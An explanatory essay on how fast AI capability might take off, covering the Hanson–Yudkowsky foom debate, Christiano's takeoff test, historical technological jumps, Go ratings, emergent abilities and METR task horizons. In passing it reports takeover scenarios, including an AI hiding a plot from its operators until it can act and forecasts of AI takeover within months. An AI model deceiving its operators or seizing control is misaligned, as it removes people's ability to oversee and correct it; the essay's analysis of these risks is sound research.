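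Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that a few insights might produce a simple learning method, which could then build a complicated system with all the modules it needed. Hanson's argument does not address this possibility. Language models fit the staff's description better than Hanson's. Engineers train one network on a vast amount of text instead of writing separate modules for grammar and chemistry, and an improvement to the training can raise the network's performance on thousands of tasks.

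### Small steps with sudden effects

Even if every advance is small, the results can arrive suddenly. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post gave the example of the atomic bomb. Many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield, until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. Hanson similarly thinks modest improvements in watching, imitating and controlling fine movements brought our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture and leave other primates far behind.

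Long tasks have thresholds too. Suppose a job consists of fifty steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A machine that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the job 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 200 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 8 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 61 percent of the time. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore turn a machine that is useless to an employer into a useful one.

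Small ideas can also speed each other up. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of 100 ideas that people combine in pairs. There are 4,950 pairs, and if 1 percent of them work, the first round yields 49 new ideas. If people keep combining untried pairs with the same success rate, the total grows from 149 to 209, 316, 596 and 1,871 over the next four rounds. No idea is bigger than any other, but the fifth round adds 26 times as many as the first. Researchers would also have to test 26 times as many pairs, so human inventors would soon fall behind, though AI systems that did research might not. Hanson's evidence that innovation comes in small steps is therefore not evidence that the steps will come slowly.

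### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

The most direct test of whether AI resembles other fields is to trace its progress to particular advances. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a language model in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less computation to match the performance of a 2012 model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

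Researchers first trained small models, replacing one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation each model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one because the improvements partly overlapped. Small refinements therefore could not explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

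They next compared two designs at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The other was the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of language models, which relates all the words in a passage to each other at once. In both, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell as a power of the computation *C* used in training:

avoidable error = *A* × *C*^(−α)

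The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the advantage of an early form of transformer was 352-fold.

Since gains in efficiency multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide the credit. A change's share is ln(its gain)/ln(total gain).

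| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

This is extremely lumpy. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times the total, but even if many small changes accounted for the whole difference, the transformer's share would be 59 percent, close to the largest advance's share in the 1/*k*² example. *The Age of Em*, published a year before the transformer, includes among its reasons the claims that the high-level design of AI systems had mattered only modestly and that new designs were increasingly rare.

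The figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolated to training runs at least ten thousand times larger. Varying the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives an estimated total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two largest innovations still account for most of the gain.

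How lumpy AI progress looks also depends on what counts as progress. Computing power grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. If that growth is included alongside better algorithms, the transformer's share drops to about 22 percent, near the 1/*k* example. One could describe scaling as a single large insight, that bigger models keep getting better, or as a long series of small increases in budgets and chip speed. The transformer itself combined several components that researchers had already tried elsewhere.

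Data may matter more than design or small refinements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with every combination of seven designs and seven text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved mainly because people collected more of the web and filtered it more carefully, which is the kind of practical work Hanson has in mind. But all seven designs were transformers, so the experiment didn't measure the largest jump, which was the transformer itself. Patel and Han also used small models, which benefit most from careful filtering, and they think the newer designs were mainly valuable for making very large training runs possible.

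Some of the gains from data may be narrower than they look. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that developers trained newer models on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to raise their test scores, whereas they trained 2023 models such as Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages.

Hanson wrote in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that three things are each rare: advances that come in very large steps, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader replied that large advances and broad ones probably go together, and the transformer was both. Its inventors at Google published it, but companies have since become more secretive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models that reached about the same test score with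 progressively less computation, and attributes the reduction about equally to methods shared across the industry and methods specific to individual firms.

Although the transformer was a large advance, it did not produce a sudden leap in ability. Developers collected its benefits gradually, as their training budgets grew about fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of this dependence:

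capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used in training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. A hundredfold leap in *A* changes nothing until *T* grows as well. A brilliant new algorithm would then have little effect until someone built the computers to use it, which supports Hanson's expectation of gradual progress even though his premise about small advances fails. The paper adds that the pattern might be a result of past choices, since developers who were buying ever more computing power had reason to look for algorithms that exploited it. If computing power became scarce, they might look for a different kind.

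Dependence on scale also makes the next large advance harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm might perform worse than existing ones in small experiments and overtake them only in large training runs. A laboratory could therefore already have an advance as important as the transformer and not know it until it ran a much larger test.

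## The debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over a sudden local takeoff

A laboratory that made such an advance and kept it secret might leave its rivals far behind. In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about an extreme version of this possibility, the foom scenario. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself would probably become far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours. It could then quickly develop technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. Hanson also expected machine minds to bring very rapid growth, but spread across an economy of competing firms.

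Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Their book also contains a transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case. Yudkowsky had a practical interest in the question because his institute was asking donors in 2006 to help it create a self-improving AI. The two men were therefore partly arguing about whether a small team could do that.

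### Engelbart's self-improving team

In Hanson's opening post, an imaginary company called UberTool plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team make better tools, and then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without getting far ahead of anyone. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software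 would have helped them much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his team's improvements did not feed back strongly enough into its further work. A better computer helps an engineer work faster but leaves the engineer's brain the same, whereas an AI that redesigns itself also improves the designer. He used "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. On this view, Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that assist researchers but weak evidence about machines that can replace them.

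Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. Leads grow when earlier wins help with later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when rivals can copy the best product or when everyone uses the same standards. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added recursivity and differences in design. They therefore largely agreed on which factors would decide the question, but made different guesses about how these would apply to AI.

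Hanson thought history suggested that leads were shrinking. The ancestors of present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. The trend rests on very few cases, and Yudkowsky did not count farming and industry as takeovers. He was more interested in human brains, which gave one species control of the planet.

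### Design, knowledge and sharing

Yudkowsky expected a jump in ability because he thought little separated the AI of the time from human intelligence. In the 2011 debate, he guessed that about ten deep insights were missing, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He also thought the right program would need little hardware. In 2008, he estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, possibly one from 1996.

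The amount of hardware an AI needs affects how fast it can improve. An AI that needs more computing power has to buy, rent or steal it, which takes time and may attract attention. If better software is enough, the AI can keep improving on the machine it already has. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky still expected algorithms to matter most, but he could not rule out that a large organization would develop the first such AI on huge amounts of hardware.

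One of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same kind of brain could later design nuclear reactors. He concluded that a small change in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

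Hanson gave more credit to the knowledge that people have accumulated since they acquired language. He said in 2011 that if someone improved the brains of a group of people and left them in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. He expected AI to need this kind of knowledge too, which is why he admired Cyc, a project that stores facts about the world in a form a computer can reason with. Its founder was Douglas Lenat, whose earlier program Eurisko had helped draw Hanson into AI. Lenat had decided that machines learned slowly because they knew too little, so his staff entered the facts by hand.

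Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He suggested replacing all the English words in an AI system with random strings of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be able to do only a little simple mathematics.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether rivals could share what their systems learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that the systems presented at conferences on general AI had very different designs, so one system could hardly use another's knowledge. He argued that even two AIs of the same design would form their own concepts after seeing an apple for the first time, and would in effect think in different languages. An AI that improved its own code would therefore keep most of the benefit.

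Hanson saw this variety as typical of a young technology. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, but most industries settle on a common design after learning what works. Hanson expected AI developers to do the same, which would make it easier for them to copy each other's improvements and harder for any one to get far ahead.

### The 2023 scoring

In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored the book's predictions on which strong evidence had appeared since 2008. 1a3orn scored them by asking whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

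| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will brain emulation come before other AI? | No | Slightly more likely than not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share learned content? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will better methods for one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
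| Does progress depend on vast computing power? | No | Largely | Hanson |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Not much | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Yes | No, it will take many | Depends on the reading |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. Hanson won three of the five questions with clear verdicts, which is the narrowest possible margin, and a different choice of questions could have reversed the result. But the three he won bear most directly on foom. The two Yudkowsky won are less relevant, because Cyc could fail and brain emulation could come late whether or not one AI gets far ahead of the rest.

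Some commenters disputed the verdict on sharing content. 1a3orn had mentioned that engineers can sometimes combine two neural networks by averaging their weights. Readers replied that this works only if the networks shared their early training, and that nobody could easily merge two language models trained on different facts. One reader added that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

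But rivals can catch up without merging networks. Hobbyists had already improved open models by training them on text written by GPT-4, and most developers had adopted the transformer after Google published it. These examples support Hanson's view that a lead is hard to keep, though less strongly than in 2023, because companies now share fewer of their methods.

Readers also objected to the verdict on computing power. One argued that if someone had sent the transformer papers back to 2008, researchers could have made rapid progress with the hardware they had. Another pointed out that a good language model can run on a laptop, even though training it takes huge amounts of computation. 1a3orn answered that the models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones, and that a mind that can't keep learning lacks a large part of intelligence.

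The estimates of AI progress since 2012 favor Hanson here, but not by a wide margin. On a logarithmic scale, the ten-million-fold growth in computing power accounts for 62 percent of the total gain (ln(10⁷)/(ln(10⁷) + ln(22,000))), and the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms accounts for the rest. Yudkowsky was badly wrong to think that hardware hardly mattered, but right that design mattered a great deal.

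1a3orn thought AI had improved through many small refinements, and cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A critic replied that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 was mostly a larger model with a lot of engineering behind it. Later measurements of lumpiness support the critic, since the transformer alone accounted for most of the measured gain in efficiency. Hanson had said that powerful insights about design were rare, which was probably his worst mistake in the debate apart from Cyc. Another commenter gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting very general designs, and Hanson credit for expecting large, expensive projects that sell their output to the world.

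Both men's views about human knowledge also had some support. Yudkowsky said in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had refuted Hanson, because it discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. DeepMind's StarCraft program, however, started from records of human games, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Human knowledge was therefore useful to AI, as Hanson had expected, though he was wrong about how AI would acquire it.

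Clear predictions were hard to find in the book's 700 pages, and 1a3orn advised readers to ignore people who claim a great track record without pointing to specific forecasts. Years after the debate, Yudkowsky said he had once argued to Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", but 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and could not find it. A later reviewer of the scoring went further and compared such writing to astrology, because even after the events had happened, readers could not agree on who had been right.

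### Hanson's 2022 update

After a run of impressive AI demonstrations, some people urged Hanson to change his mind about foom. He replied in May 2022 with *Foom Update*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that recent systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He added that the systems' values were simple and separate from their other parts, which made a sudden change of goals less likely.

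One reader suggested a middle case, "HAFOOM", or human-assisted foom, in which better AI tools help people improve AI. That describes 2026 better than Hanson's first observation does. In February, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. He expected each laboratory's workforce, counting AI systems, to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that a takeoff toward fully automated AI research is already happening. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has seen the work up close but also has a stake in how people view it.

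AI's help with research is still a long way from foom. Twenty years of progress in two weeks would require research to go about 520 times as fast as usual, or about nine doublings in speed. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. That is one of those doublings, and it took a company with thousands of employees and enormous data centers.

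Whether the other eight will follow is now a mainstream dispute. Naam (2026) gives the skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Smith (2026) complains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about this possibility.

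Hanson's second observation has held up better, though *Lossy self-improvement* reports that only two or three laboratories now have the best models. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the best score had risen sixteenfold in thirteen months. OpenAI's model was therefore about three months behind if scores grow by a constant percentage each month, or about seven months behind if they rise by a constant number of points. Other tests might give smaller gaps, and companies also have unreleased models.

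A lead of a few months matters more if the takeoff is fast. If AI takes ten years to get from human level to far beyond it, rivals have plenty of time to catch up. If it takes two weeks, a company three months ahead could finish before anyone else started. Small gaps between competitors are therefore evidence against a single winner only if something else rules out a very fast takeoff.

### Christiano's four-year test

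In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes how Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side. Christiano agreed with Hanson that AI would advance without a sudden leap, but he did not expect it to take a century. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, far above anything on record for the world economy.

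He reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would also be very valuable. If a company could raise money to build an AI able to take over the world, another company would have had good reason six months earlier to spend half as much on an AI that would only transform the world. Nuclear weapons were the strongest counterexample he knew of.

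Christiano found the comparison with chimpanzees less convincing. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science or running an economy, so their uselessness at these tasks is little evidence of how hard it is to build something between a chimpanzee and a human. AI developers try to make every model useful, so Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily.

Hanson's growth forecast could fall on either side of Christiano's test. Suppose growth speeds up by the same factor *x* every year. If output doubles once in a given year, the number of doublings in the four years before it is

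1/*x* + 1/*x*² + 1/*x*³ + 1/*x*⁴

This reaches 1 when *x* is about 1.93, so the takeoff counts as slow only if the growth rate rises by less than that factor each year. Shortening the doubling time from fifteen years to one month makes growth 180 times as fast. At a factor of 1.93 a year, that takes ln(180)/ln(1.93), or about eight years. Hanson usually expects the transition to take between five and ten years. A five-year transition would be fast by Christiano's definition and a ten-year one would be slow, though both fit Hanson's picture of gradual innovation.

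*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains why AI could develop gradually and still fail the test. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, its output can multiply for years before anyone notices a change in the total. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, considers a simple case in which AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table shows the results for several rates, with human output held constant.

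| Growth of AI output each year | AI output relative to human output when total output first begins to double in a year | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |

At threefold growth, a little growth in human output is enough to complete the four-year doubling. Above that rate, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. If revenue were a good measure of output and kept growing at that pace, it would belong in the last row.

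The reply also gives reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this model implies. One is that people and machines are usually more productive together than apart. The writer thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter expected such effects to be negligible. The writer had raised the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, but still gave a truly sudden jump less than 10 percent.

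Tom Davidson's later model also describes progress that is continuous but very quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

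### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay on September 14, 2021. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* reports that Christiano expected investment and ability to rise steadily, and the world to look very strange already by the time general AI arrived. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from having a large effect on output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because most of the delay comes from approval and distribution.

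He also argued that a technology with 95 percent of the right parts does not have even 10 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly nearly as well as their first airplane, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had a tenth as many transactions. An AI that could hide 95 percent of a plot from its operators would have reason to wait, but one that could hide all of it might act. In each case the technology could improve gradually while its effects changed abruptly.

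Christiano had argued that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron causes the release of others. If each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor, although the reactors are nearly identical.

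The example shows that gradual improvement in a system can produce an explosion, but it doesn't show that the explosion would come without warning. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to *k* further improvements through AI's own research. One improvement made by people then produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5, AI doubles the effect of human research, and at *k* = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. Researchers would therefore see progress speeding up before *k* reached 1. If it rose slowly, they might have years of warning, as Christiano expected. If one new method raised it from 0.5 to 1.1, they might have almost none. METR's estimate of a doubled pace would correspond to a *k* of at most 0.5 in this simple model, but it cannot predict how quickly *k* will rise.

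Yudkowsky's examples are also selective. Bitcoin became valuable partly because other people used it, and an aircraft either stays in the air or doesn't. A translation program that makes a few more errors than the best one can still save its users a lot of work. Language models have so far been more like the translation program, since customers paid billions of dollars for versions that made many mistakes. Yudkowsky could reply that selling useful assistants doesn't rule out a later jump, and he did say that companies might earn money from weaker systems for some time before the end.

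His claim about output has held up better so far. In 2026, the world economy was still growing at close to its usual rate, even though AI had disproved famous conjectures and taken over much programming work. The two men had also bet on whether AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who thought it more likely, won, though one contest is little evidence about takeoff.

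Christiano has since become far more worried. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. If AIs took over by the end of 2027, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast under his own definition. World output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, so it would have to rise by more than 80 percent in 2027 alone to complete a four-year doubling. His original argument that weaker AI would come first could still be correct, because models would have improved steadily for years before the takeover without doubling the economy.

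## Measuring jumps in technology and in AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about sudden change mostly by trading examples, such as the first airplane and the atomic bomb. AI Impacts spent several years collecting such cases more systematically. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers substantially revised in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

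size of a discontinuity = (new value − value the trend predicts) / yearly progress before the jump

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. At that rate, it would be 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years ahead of it. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses logarithms.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress lets us compare technologies as different as bridges and explosives, but the result depends on the trend fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing at a steady rate, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But Royal Navy warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for large ships in general, had been growing faster and faster. If that acceleration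 was the trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

### Ten jumps of a century or more

AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, many of them from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. According to Discover Magazine, it also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers collected data on 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a century in 15. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out an ordinary fluctuation. Twelve trends had a robust jump of at least a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

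| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
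| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The rate of 12 in 38 is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. But some of its trends cover only a short period, so it may have missed jumps in those. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend. That is compatible with Hanson's view that most progress comes in small steps, but Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the jumps were more common than she had thought.

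Whether a technology shows a jump depends heavily on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper. AI Impacts found no jump in deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. Trends in single product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. A jump in one AI test score is therefore more likely than a jump in the overall value of AI systems, which is closer to what Hanson forecasts.

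Several of the jumps came from steady progress that nobody could use until it passed a threshold. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ocean liners. But airplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross, and their speed grew along with their range. When one made the trip in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have seen the jump coming by watching both range and speed, but not by watching only records for the crossing.

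Jumps also often began a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterward, rather than a pause until the old trend catches up.

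### Chess and Go

Games have the longest consistent records of AI performance. Players and programs get Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. In her 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of it from better hardware. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have been about 500 points, enough for the new program to score around 95 percent against the old one. AI Impacts found no such jump between 1984 and 2018. The largest departure Grace noted was a 2008 program that was four years ahead of the trend.

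Even this smooth trend had a sudden effect on human champions. A champion rated 200 points above the best program can expect to score 76 percent against it. With programs gaining 50 points a year, the match is even after four years, and after eight the champion can expect to score 24 percent.

Progress in Go looked more like a real jump. Grace's study found that Go programs had improved by about one stone (one amateur rank) a year for three decades. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, told Wired that beating a top professional might take ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later.

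*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated AlphaGo on several sets of computers. It equates one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points, and the last column uses that conversion.

| Program | Processors used during play | Elo rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo, one graphics chip | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 1.1 |
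| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 5.3 |

If the trend is one rank a year, the strongest version was about five years ahead of it, which is half of what AI Impacts counts as a moderate jump. Moving from one machine to many added 250 of the 1,211 points, so extra computing power accounts for at least 21 percent of the gain. But even the single machine had eight GPUs, which Crazy Stone did not use. If the version with one GPU is the fairer comparison, the share rises to 79 percent. No exact split exists, because the older program could not have used the GPUs. These figures exclude training, which took about four weeks on 50 GPUs.

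*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives ratings of 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 4,858 for a version from early 2017 and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. That put AlphaGo Zero about 14 ranks above Crazy Stone two years later, or 12 years ahead of the trend. The largest single step was the first, at five years. The ratings probably exaggerate the later gains, because they come largely from games between versions of AlphaGo, and the conversion to ranks was meant for amateurs. Still, the record resembles the pattern that Grace noticed, in which a moderate jump begins a period of much faster growth. Hanson's comparison of AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake leaves out this faster growth, because an earthquake doesn't change the rate at which the ground moves for years afterward.

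### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Language models seemed to offer many more examples of jumps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 got almost no addition problems right until the training computation reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then their scores rose sharply. LaMDA models needed about five times as much.

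Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the same answers showed steady improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

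For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

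If accuracy per step rose by ten points with each new model, the first three models would probably solve no more than a few tasks on a test of 100. The fourth would solve about 11 and the fifth about 35. Someone who saw only the number of tasks solved would think that the ability had appeared suddenly, even though accuracy per step rose steadily.

Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tests scored this way, models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. All-or-nothing scoring is also often what matters to users, since a program with nine correct steps and one wrong one may not run. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that a forecaster can often predict a sudden gain in usefulness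 by measuring performance on the individual steps, but they did not show that the gain is an illusion.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

METR, the testing organization, tries to avoid this problem by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of this form:

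chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds on 80 percent of ten-hour tasks and 98 percent of one-hour tasks.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer quickly raise the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's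 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) cites a report that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

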